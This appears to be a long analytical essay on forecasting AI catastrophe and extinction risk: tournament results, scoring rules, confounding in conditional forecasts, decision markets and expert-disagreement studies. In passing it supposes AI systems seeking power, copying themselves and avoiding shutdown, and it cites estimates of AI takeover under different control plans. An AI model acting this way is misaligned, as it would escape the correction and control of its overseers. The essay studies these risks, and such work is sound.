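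The table gives the median forecasts of all superforecasters and all AI experts. A catastrophe here means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction means that AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Neither definition includes disempowerment, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 5% from the survey.

| By | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, AI experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, AI experts |
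|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

Estimates varied widely within each group. For extinction by 2100, the middle half of AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the middle half of superforecasters' estimates from almost zero to 1%. Only 29 AI experts answered that question, so their median is also uncertain. Grace and colleagues cite a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for that median.

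These gaps narrowed little over months of argument. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the organisers' conclusion that few participants changed their minds, despite payments for persuading others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to basic differences in worldview.

The two groups nevertheless agreed surprisingly often about priorities. Before and after the tournament, the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, and how they would assign 100 new researchers. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time. The organisers also asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophic risks. Both groups again gave AI the most, except that after the tournament superforecasters gave more to nuclear risk.

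So the eightfold gap between 0.38% and 3% would not have changed which risk a funder with a little more money put first. Superforecasters preferred to spend extra money on AI risk even though they put the chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, nearly twice their figure for AI catastrophe. Hadshar attributes this to their belief that AI risk was underfunded, which would make the next dollar more useful there. The budgets were hypothetical, but the choices suggest that participants considered what the money would achieve as well as how likely each disaster was.

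### How the nearer forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters underestimated it more. According to a machine-written summary on the reference site Longterm Wiki, they had given the AI advances that happened an average probability of 9.7%, while experts had given them 24.6%.

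Narayanan and Kapoor had written that if anyone's estimates deserved weight, it was those of forecasting experts, because specialists usually predict less well. The tournament's results on AI progress go against this view, but they don't confirm the specialists' 3% estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risk.

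The Metaculus employee's defence of catastrophe forecasts included trusting people less if AI progress keeps surprising them. This is sensible for forecasts of progress, but the tournament results weaken it as a defence of catastrophe forecasts. The more accurate forecasters in the tournament were neither more nor less worried than the others, so identifying them would not have shown which estimate of extinction risk to use.

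Expecting slow AI progress might still explain part of the superforecasters' optimism. A survey after the tournament asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% for AI-caused extinction without it. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, so it was still six times the superforecasters' when both groups made the same assumption about progress.

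The AI Impacts surveys also show that expectations about speed and danger can change separately. Between 2022 and 2023, the year by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year in the previous six. Over the same period, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

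Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, that too few AI forecasts have resolved to check whether forecasters are well calibrated. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) may help. The panel's experts are questioned repeatedly about AI's capabilities, adoption and impact, so their earlier answers can be compared with events. Narayanan is a co-author, which is consistent with his and Kapoor's published support for forecasting AI milestones and economic effects.

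### The case that the numbers are too unreliable

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, should be able to give reasons those people could reasonably accept. In their view, a bare probability isn't such a reason, so a forecaster must justify it with past cases, a theory or a record of successful forecasts. They argue that none of these is available for extinction by AI, but accept that companies and other private decision-makers may still find the forecasts useful.

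Past cases help forecasters only if they form a reference class, a set of cases that resemble the event in question. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass casualties as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they would lose control of it.

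Even plentiful data may not help much in estimating the probability of extinction. Titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, which found a regular relationship between an attack's death toll and its frequency. Extending the trend line to a death toll equal to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the pattern holds over three orders of magnitude in death toll, and the extension covers another seven. A very slight downward curve in the line could make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

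The Metaculus employee replied that many serious risks, including nuclear escalation, have no clear reference class, and that forecasts can still track evidence as it arrives. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 at 34%. They had raised it to 45% by 28 January, and it jumped to 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecast was useful even though the event was unusual. But forecasters of extinction lack three advantages that these users had: countries had invaded one another many times, observers could watch events unfold, and the question was settled within months.

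A theory could replace past cases if it were reliable, as physics is for asteroids. Attempts to predict when AI will match people often assume that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, then estimate how much that is. Narayanan and Kapoor consider both steps tenuous, and neither step addresses loss of control. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power are informative about the near future, but these trends bear on how capable AI will become, not on whether people will lose control of it.

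Some forecasters instead divide a catastrophe into steps. Hadshar reproduces Joseph Carlsmith's estimate for AI systems that can plan and act strategically. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that building them would become feasible by 2070, and an 80% chance that there would then be strong incentives to deploy them. He then gave a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than superficially attractive but dangerous ones, and a 65% chance that some deployed systems would seek power in ways that did great damage. Multiplying these gives about 14%. The steps make the reasoning easier to examine, but each figure is still a judgement. If all four were a quarter lower, the result would be about 4%.

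Splitting a forecast into steps can also mislead when the steps are related. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Titotal thinks the most likely mistake was ignoring that success at one stage made success at the next more probable.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's ordinary record can't show whether they exaggerate very small risks. Their supporting calculation uses the logarithmic score, a common measure of skill, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. It compares two forecasters who always know an event's true probability, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

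The second forecaster's habit matters only for the 1% of events whose true probability is below 1%. It lowers the score on those events by about 0.0025 on average, or 0.000025 per event over the whole set. Luck affects the score far more. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of the scores at about 0.1, so a single event's score typically varies by about 0.3. Averaging over N events divides this noise by the square root of N, so the noise falls to the size of the difference only when N exceeds a hundred million. With the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, they find that detecting the difference would take about a trillion forecasts.

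These enormous numbers depend on a comparison in which the two forecasters answer different questions, so one may get luckier events, and 99% of the events provide no evidence about the habit. If both forecasters answered the same questions, the same approach would require about a hundred thousand questions. If all those questions had true probabilities below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none happens. If the forecasts were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that.

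People's skill at forecasting rare events can be tested in principle. For extinction by AI, the test would require hundreds of resolved events similar enough that skill at forecasting them would carry over to forecasting extinction, and no such events exist. The objection about skill is sound, but it depends more on the lack of comparable events than on the size of the sample.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. One reason is that people who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. The AI Impacts evidence on who responded to the survey doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't cover who entered the field. Another reason is that the logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, which encourages people with vague beliefs to choose high numbers.

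This second reason is less damaging than it looks. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such an average may not express what the person really believes, but it is the right number for the threshold formula because expected loss also depends on the average.

### Whether policy can avoid an estimate

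If nobody can show that the risk is large, nobody can show that it is small either, as one reader told Narayanan and Kapoor. AI Impacts goes further and argues that every policy relies on guesses about the future. A government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is guessing at the size of the benefits and harms, whether or not it writes down a probability.

This is truer of some policies than others. The measures that Narayanan and Kapoor favour would help even if the risk were negligible, so adopting one requires estimating only its ordinary costs and benefits. Rejecting a further measure, however, can imply a view about the size of the risk. The $1 trillion programme considered earlier had a threshold of 0.125% if it removed a tenth of the risk, so someone who accepts those figures and still refuses to pay is acting as if the risk were below that threshold.

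One can avoid that implication by denying that a measure would help, as Narayanan and Kapoor do for restrictions on AI development. But their claim that restrictions would probably backfire is also a forecast about AI catastrophe, and by their own standards it needs support from a reference class, a theory or a record. The Metaculus employee asked how much restrictions would raise the risk, and what range of estimates Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred policies were meant to cover. The range matters because measures that are adequate at 0.1% may be far from adequate at 20%.

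Their appeal to the burden of proof is harder to dismiss. A society can require strong justification for limits on freedom without estimating any particular danger, just as a court can presume innocence without calculating the chance of guilt. But a person who would keep that rule at a risk of 0.01% and abandon it at 50% has a threshold somewhere in between. The probability can therefore still determine whether a limit is justified, even though the rule puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes it.

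Sarma and colleagues at RAND propose a way to use forecasts without agreeing on exact probabilities. They think governments should prepare for several possible AI futures, as defence planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first settling how likely it is. They also think officials have made little use of forecasts partly because a probability alone doesn't show how a decision would change it, and they recommend asking forecasters how their estimates would differ under different policies.

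## Conditional forecasts and the effect of an intervention

A headline probability is an average over what people may do, so RAND's advice to ask forecasters about particular policies makes sense. Two people might both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 18%. One thinks it is 18% whether or not governments sign a treaty limiting AI development. The other thinks it is 30% without a treaty and 6% with one, and puts the chance of a treaty at 50%. Only the second person has a reason to work for the treaty. If a campaign raised the chance of a treaty to 60%, the second person's headline probability would fall to 15.6%, while the first person's would stay at 18%.

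The second person's headline also depends on how people respond to it. Suppose governments would sign the treaty if and only if a trusted forecaster put the risk above 10%. Then no number the forecaster published would be correct, because any figure above 10% would bring about the treaty and make the true risk 6%, while any other figure would leave the world without a treaty and make the true risk 30%.

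Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, illustrate the problem with Covid-19. If officials impose social distancing whenever they expect many infections, and distancing always works, a forecast of many infections turns out wrong. A forecast of few also turns out wrong, because officials then do nothing and infections spread. A pair of conditional forecasts, many infections without distancing and few with it, avoids this because it stays true whatever officials do after reading it. But the solution depends on two assumptions: the forecast affects infections only through the officials' decision, and nothing else influences both that decision and the number of infections. In AI policy, the second assumption would often be false.

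### A helpful pause that looks harmful

Suppose alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, is equally likely to be hard or easy. A pause in development would cut the risk of catastrophe by a quarter in both cases, from 40% to 30% if alignment is hard and from 4% to 3% if it is easy. Governments are more likely to pause development if researchers keep finding alarming problems, so the chance of a pause is 80% if alignment is hard and 10% if it is easy.

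A forecaster who believes all this and learns that a pause has happened should conclude that alignment is probably hard. The chance that it is hard rises from 50% to about 89% (0.40 divided by 0.45), and the forecast of catastrophe is 27%. A forecaster who learns that no pause has happened should conclude that alignment is probably easy, and the forecast is about 10.5%.

| | Without a pause | With a pause |
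|---|---|---|
| Risk if alignment is hard | 40% | 30% |
| Risk if alignment is easy | 4% | 3% |
| Conditional forecast | about 10.5% | 27% |
| Risk if the choice ignored how hard alignment is | 22% | 16.5% |

Both conditional forecasts are correct, but a minister who saw only them would wrongly think that pausing more than doubled the risk. Someone who hears that a pause has begun and is deciding whether to stock a shelter should use 27%. The minister needs to know how a pause would change the risk and, without evidence about how hard alignment is, should compare 22% with 16.5%.

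Statisticians distinguish these quantities with notation associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(A|B) is the ordinary conditional probability, whereas P(A|do(B)) is the probability of A if someone makes B happen, whatever would otherwise have determined it. In the pause example, with A for catastrophe and B for a pause,

P(A|B) = P(A|B, hard) × P(hard|B) + P(A|B, easy) × P(easy|B)

P(A|do(B)) = P(A|B, hard) × P(hard) + P(A|B, easy) × P(easy).

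Both lines use risks of 30% and 3% but weight them differently. The first line uses weights of 89% and 11%, because seeing a pause is evidence about how hard alignment is. The second uses 50% and 50%, because imposing a pause doesn't make alignment any harder. The difficulty of alignment is a confounder, meaning that it influences both the action and the outcome. The second line is valid only if there are no other confounders.

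Medical researchers have the same problem. Dynomight gives the example of vitamin D in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. People with high levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer and thinner, and they smoke less. Randomised trials, which remove those differences, suggest that taking the vitamin reduces the risk of death only slightly, if at all.

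Confounding can also make a policy look better than it is. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk of AI takeover under five levels of effort to prevent it, from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E, which involves almost no dedicated effort. A government that adopted Plan A might lower the risk by less than this difference of 68 percentage points, because a world in which Plan A was adopted might also have more cautious companies and less international rivalry, which would lower the risk under any plan.

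"The risk if developers go full speed" could mean either the conditional probability of catastrophe or the effect of going full speed. The conditional probability would understate the danger that speed adds if developers went full speed because their safety tests looked reassuring, and overstate it if they did so because they were reckless in general. Christiano was probably describing the effect of speed when he gave his estimates, but a survey that asked hundreds of people the same question would get a mixture of both.

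More careful wording can help. A survey could ask about the risk if a court stopped AI development for a year on grounds unrelated to safety. It could also ask for the chance of the hard case, and for the risk with and without a pause in the hard and easy cases separately. This second approach requires five numbers instead of two, and it works only if respondents agree on what "hard" means and the survey hasn't missed another confounder.

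Boeken and colleagues' solution for self-defeating forecasts also fails when there is confounding. If the 27% forecast alarmed governments into pausing in every case, a pause would no longer be evidence that alignment was hard. The risk given a pause would then be 16.5%, so the published forecast would be wrong.

### Decision markets

Betting markets show how hard it is to get causal estimates even from people with money at stake. A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 12 cents suggests a probability of about 12%. A conditional market refunds every bet unless a specified condition is met. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to advise decision-makers, and he named their use in government "futarchy". His lecture slides *Conditional Markets* describe one market on whether war will follow if the United States moves troops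 and another on whether it will follow if the troops stay put. The government would compare the two prices before giving the order.

Those prices estimate P(A|B), not P(A|do(B)). Anders_H, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, pointed this out in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), and Dynomight compared conditional markets to observational studies in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022). Dynomight later gave the example of markets on nuclear war, including one conditional on Donald Trump ordering a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider the danger of American and Russian forces shooting at each other. They would also reason that a president who gave such an order was in a belligerent mood and might take other risks. The price would reflect both considerations, but the president's advisers would want to know only the danger created by the order itself.

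Letting the market make the decision would stop anyone's mood from affecting it, but Dynomight argues, using an example with two coins, that prices could still favour the worse option. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 for heads, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price at the close, and holders of the other coin's contracts get their money back. Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but traders should pay more for coin B. If someone discovers that B always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay out. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the organiser will refund the bets.

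Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and revealed the truth about coin B a day before the close. Until then, traders had bid B's price far above A's, but the prices were right at the close. Dynomight then described a version in which the distortion could last to the end. Each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market closes immediately, and an equal chance that the organiser reveals which kind of coin B is. If traders care only about their average winnings, B should trade at about 74 cents before the revelation, well above its 59% chance of heads. Choosing B does little harm here because the coins are so similar. But by the same arithmetic, B would still trade above A and be chosen if its chance of heads were only 45%.

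Changing the payout rule can't solve the problem as long as the market refunds bets on a rejected option. Dynomight proves this by imagining two traders who agree about everything that would happen if the bet stood but disagree about what would happen if it were refunded. Under any payout rule, they expect the same winnings and bid the same amount, so nobody can tell from their bids that one of them thinks the option is worse overall.

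In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that prices are badly biased in both versions of the coin market, but thinks a well-designed market can avoid the bias. The bias arises when new information appears after traders set a price, and someone uses that information to decide. Hanson would let people with inside information trade, so that prices reflect what they know, and would announce the time of the decision just beforehand. When nobody knows the right time in advance, the market could offer coin A, coin B, or waiting as options at each possible time.

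In the comments on Dynomight's essay, one reader argued that distorted prices affect only options that are unlikely to win, because anyone who bids a bad option into first place will have to keep the bet. That is true if no news can arrive between the bid and the decision. But in the version with a random closing date, news can arrive in that interval, and the worse coin wins.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson had already accepted that a decision-maker wants to know what each choice would cause. In his example, a board knows exactly what a company would be worth with and without its chief executive, while traders know only the range of possible values. For some ranges, prices favour keeping the executive even though dismissal would be better on average. He designed the example as a worst case and thinks the problem is rare overall. It may be more common in AI policy, because companies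 and governments would base decisions about whether to pause largely on test results that outsiders haven't seen.

Randomising some decisions breaks the link between the choice and what the decision-maker knows. Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a government would otherwise adopt, because dropping a planned change is less burdensome than imposing an unwanted one. The pause example suggests that the bets would need to be conditional on the random decision itself. If dice blocked 5% of pauses, the forecast for all cases without a pause would rise only from 10.5% to 11.5%, because in most of those cases the government would still have seen little danger. Comparing the 36% risk where the dice blocked a pause with the 27% risk where the pause went ahead gives the correct effect, a cut of one quarter.

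Random choice also helps keep forecasters honest. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), always choosing the option with the best forecast doesn't reliably reward truthful reports, whatever rule scores them. If a forecaster talks an option down until the government rejects it, the option's outcome is never observed, so the forecast can't be checked against it. Every option therefore needs some chance of being chosen, which means the decision-maker must sometimes take an action that forecasters expect to be worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) tries to remove this drawback by rewarding forecasters for predicting something observable that stands in for the consequences of each action.

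Random assignment and forecasting are more promising for small decisions than for whether to pause AI. A government is unlikely to make that decision at random, and a prediction market can't pay its winners after human extinction. But a regulator with too few inspectors could choose at random which AI systems to inspect first, and forecasters could predict how many serious security faults the owners would fix within a year. The results would show how inspections affect the number of faults fixed. Somebody would still have to judge how much fixing those faults reduces the chance of catastrophe.

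### Asking for a policy instead of a probability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, wants people to stop exchanging values of p(doom). *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post, reproduces his five objections. He argues that people need to know the chance of doom given particular actions, and that those who share a number may have very different models of the world. He also argues that forcing a rough intuition into a number may damage the intuition, and that most people lack the calibration training to make their number meaningful. Finally, he says the number has become "some sort of weird astrological sign", which makes it harder to think calmly about the facts behind it.

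The treaty example supports the first two objections, and the survey in which the public's median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million supports the fourth. The third is more doubtful. One commenter replied that numbers are clearer than words and let people check whether their beliefs are consistent, which is how a forecaster would notice that 15% and 7% don't add up to 20%. Another said that whenever a post contained a number, about half the comments would be about it.

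When a reader suggested that Yudkowsky's essay "Death with Dignity" had helped start the fashion for p(doom), he answered that the essay was about fighting for *changes* in log-odds and never gave an absolute number. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. An action that halves the odds of doom always changes the log-odds by the same amount, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting probability. It would reduce a 50% risk to 33%, a 99% risk to 98% and a 2% risk to 1%. So even someone who measures progress in log-odds needs a rough idea of the starting probability to know how much an action is worth.

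Yudkowsky would ask people for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that they think would prevent extinction, instead of their p(doom). One commenter thought a permanent worldwide halt enforced by the United States and China could be sufficient if human-level AI required far more computing power than today's models use. If a training run costing less than $50 million could produce it, perhaps no policy would be. The commenter's answer depended on the cost of building dangerous AI, which a high p(doom) would not have revealed. Another commenter recalled an argument about free speech that made no progress until the two sides discussed specific rules for social media and quickly agreed.

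Other readers found the question badly formed. It is unclear whose policy is meant: the United Nations', American regulators', the leading AI companies' or a charitable funder's. A policy that is both necessary and sufficient may not exist, since several policies might each be enough, and then none would be necessary. Asking for a *minimal sufficient* policy would avoid that difficulty. One critic worried that the question would draw attention to a single dramatic measure when several modest ones might work together, but a defender pointed out that a combination of policies is also a policy.

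A policy can also reduce the risk of extinction without eliminating it. One reader asked whether a sufficient policy had to bring the risk down to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. Another suggested a level no higher than the background risk of nuclear war, and a third remembered Yudkowsky saying he would accept any solution with at most a 50% chance of doom. Someone else found this pedantic, because a person who says a new hinge will fix a door needn't add a probability. The critic answered that doors are much easier to understand than the future, and that nobody in 1920 could have named the minimum policy that would keep Germany from invading France for 50 years. It would have been more useful to ask which policies best supported peace, and how.

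The critic is right about decisions. Under the threshold formula, a measure that cuts the risk from 30% to 15% at modest cost is well worth taking, but someone looking only for sufficient policies might reject it. Yudkowsky's question is a good way to find out how people think the danger works, but a funder choosing between measures also needs to know what each would cost and how much it would reduce the risk if it weren't sufficient.

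One commenter called "What's your P(AI takeover)" a "totally reasonable question" and said it would be crazy never to answer it when discussing takeover risk. But the commenter accepted that the answer depends on the variables that matter for decisions, and considered it more valuable to know the chances of a bad outcome given both the hidden facts about misalignment and the strategy for reducing the risk. The first two rows of the pause table give these chances. They hold the difficulty of alignment fixed, so it can't confound them. Calculating the average effect of a pause also requires the chance that alignment is hard. Calculating the headline probability requires that too, along with the chance of a pause if alignment is hard and the chance of one if it isn't.

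### Compared with what?

Measuring the effect of an intervention requires a baseline, and AI has no obvious baseline. In climate policy, analysts can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions, because companies have little reason to care about their emissions unless they have an incentive to cut them. In AI, ordinary product development already includes some safety work, since customers want systems they can control. Christiano faced this problem in his 2023 estimate for a world with no effort to prevent takeover, because he found it hard to separate voluntary measures from government regulation.

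The LessWrong post proposed separating the overall risk from the risk if someone built superintelligence soon, under present conditions and techniques. A commenter objected that developers will use different techniques by then, so the second figure could greatly overstate the danger, and that people would confuse it with a forecast of the current trajectory.

The baseline for a decision is what would happen without the measure under consideration, as in the threshold formula. Suppose the risk is 30% if companies do no safety testing, 20% with the testing they would do voluntarily, and 18% if a law requires more. A legislator should weigh the law's cost against the 2 percentage points of risk it removes beyond voluntary testing, not the 12-point difference from no testing.

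Other policies change the baseline too. If either of two measures alone would cut a 20% risk to 10%, and both together would cut it to 9%, each lowers the risk by 10 percentage points without the other but by only 1 point once the other is in place. If two ministries each claimed a 10-point reduction, their claims would add up to the full 20 points, although the risk would have fallen by only 11.

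### What one actor can change

To find the effect of one person or organisation working for a policy, even a correct estimate of the policy's effect has to be multiplied by how much they raise its chance of being adopted. In the opening example, the treaty lowers the risk by 24 percentage points. A funder whose campaign raises the chance of a treaty from 50% to 50.5% lowers the risk by 0.5% of that, or 0.12 points. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, the treaty is worth up to 240 units and the campaign up to 1.2. A research grant that cost the same as the campaign and lowered the risk by 0.3 points would be the better choice, although the treaty itself would lower the risk 80 times as much as the grant.

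A headline is also more misleading for an actor whose choice has a large effect on the risk. The funder's choice barely alters the overall risk, so the headline is close to the risk without the campaign. But for a government that is likely to adopt a powerful measure itself, the headline can be well below the risk without that measure. In the earlier example, the headline was 11% and the risk without the government's measure was 20%.

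Shares are harder to assign when the effect of one actor's decision depends on another's. If the treaty works only when both the United States and China sign, and China has a 40% chance of signing whatever the United States does, an American signature lowers the risk by 9.6 points on average. If an American signature would instead raise China's chance from 40% to 70%, the average reduction is 16.8 points. The American decision then depends more on how China would respond than on whether the headline probability is 10% or 20%.

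## Studies that asked what would change the risk

Between 2022 and 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute and the forecasting platform Metaculus ran several projects in which people estimated how particular events or policies would change the risk of catastrophe. Most of the answers were conditional probabilities, so confounding can distort them, just as it made a helpful pause look harmful.

### Conditional trees

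In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the events that would be most informative about the risk of extinction from AI. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, as the 2022 tournament had defined it. Thirteen of the 21 experts said more than 10%. The interviewer then asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change this estimate considerably, and asked what the new estimate would be if each event happened. A conditional tree is a diagram of the answers, in which successive events branch towards extinction or survival.

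The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions. One was whether, by 2030, AI systems in any country would prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or cause one of several comparable losses of freedom. Eight superforecasters later assessed 13 of the new questions, along with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. For events up to 2030, the new questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. If the two kinds were equally informative, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in 40. For 2050–2070, the new questions were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

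McCaslin and colleagues call their measure of informativeness "value of information". It measures how much the answer to a question would move someone's belief on average, allowing for how likely each answer is. They report it as a percentage of the most any question could achieve, which would be to settle whether extinction happens. Write U for extinction, C for the event in the question and H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) for the uncertainty in a probability q, which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The percentage is then

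1 − [P(C) × H(P(U|C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))] / H(P(U)).

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and considers an event with a 20% chance of happening. The person's estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Finding out whether it happened would remove about 5% of the person's uncertainty.

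Even the best questions in the test removed little uncertainty. The top new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.3%, while the top popular question scored 0.28%. The ninefold advantage is also partly due to how the questions were selected. The researchers chose most of the 13 new questions because they had done well in a quick preliminary round with the same eight superforecasters, but chose the popular questions by how many people had answered them.

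The preliminary round was unreliable. The question about large-scale deaths had failed it, and one of the 2030 questions, which the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half, later got the second-highest score from a separate group of experts. A high average often depended on one person's strong opinion, and for every question at least one respondent would have learned little or nothing from the answer.

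### Moving a belief without changing a choice

In decision theory, by contrast, information is worth nothing if no answer would change what someone does. Suppose the person who starts at 25% again faces a loss of 1,000 units and can halve the risk with an action that costs 20, and that the estimates give the risk without further action. Acting is then worthwhile if the risk is above 4%. The person should act whether the estimate falls to 6.2% or rises to 29.7%, so the answer is worth nothing to them.

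If the action removes only a fifth of the risk, its threshold is 10%, so a fall to 6.2% would change the choice. The action would then prevent a loss of 12.4, so doing nothing would save 7.6. That answer has a 20% chance of occurring, so the information is worth about 1.5. The question scores 5% on the belief-based measure in both cases.

The measure can also miss information that matters, such as what fraction of the risk an action would remove. If forecasters expect governments to ignore the action, learning how well it works won't change their estimates of extinction risk, so a question about its effectiveness will score close to zero. McCaslin and colleagues present their method as a first step, after which forecasters would predict which policies reduce the risk most and what they would cost.

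The trees also don't distinguish causes of risk from signs of it, because McCaslin and colleagues accepted any event that would change an estimate, whether or not it would affect the risk. For example, a yes to the question about lost freedoms would multiply the estimated risk of extinction by about 1.9 among the experts and 13 among the superforecasters. Will Aldred, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, was surprised that the experts' estimates rose so much. Such an event would suggest that AI was more dangerous than people had thought, but it might also frighten governments into acting, which could lower the risk overall.

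The Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that these experts might not expect this kind of warning to provoke a useful response. It added that worried participants in another project said their estimates would *fall* after escalating incidents that killed many people or did great damage, mostly for the reason Aldred gave. A government cannot learn from either answer what it would gain by preventing such an incident. Preventing it would avert the immediate harm, but might remove the warning and leave the underlying danger in place.

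### The adversarial collaboration

The project with the escalating incidents was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, after the 2022 tournament had left experts and superforecasters far apart. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 "concerned" experts and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year.

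The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Persuasion explained little of this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because officials and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Rosenberg and colleagues also judged that each side could summarise the other's arguments well. But one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the first point in the concerned group's own account, that survival requires many things to go right, some of which look unlikely.

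Participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, mostly questions that would have answers by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration. The concerned group would be reassured if there were no such finding, because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing.

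Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair, one person from each side, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%. Other cruxes mattered mainly to one side. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and AI systems that tried to gain power. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects and many of its capabilities were weak cruxes for both. Each side also said it would learn a lot from seeing its own peers change their minds.

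People can disagree this much and still share one question whose answer would bring them together, although the Institute suggests they probably can't, because they would then already disagree less. Suppose two people agree that catastrophe has a 25% chance if AI gains some ability by 2030 and no chance otherwise, but one thinks the ability 90% likely and the other 1%. They are about 22 percentage points apart now and will agree completely in 2030. The participants evidently didn't disagree in this way. They differed mainly about what events would mean, which suggests that waiting until 2030 won't settle their dispute. Several answers together might narrow the gap further than one, but the researchers had not asked how the cruxes were related.

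The two sides were much closer on a longer and broader question. The concerned group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Very bad outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The question both extended the period and added milder outcomes, so the answers don't show how much each change narrowed the gap. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. But their median dates for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

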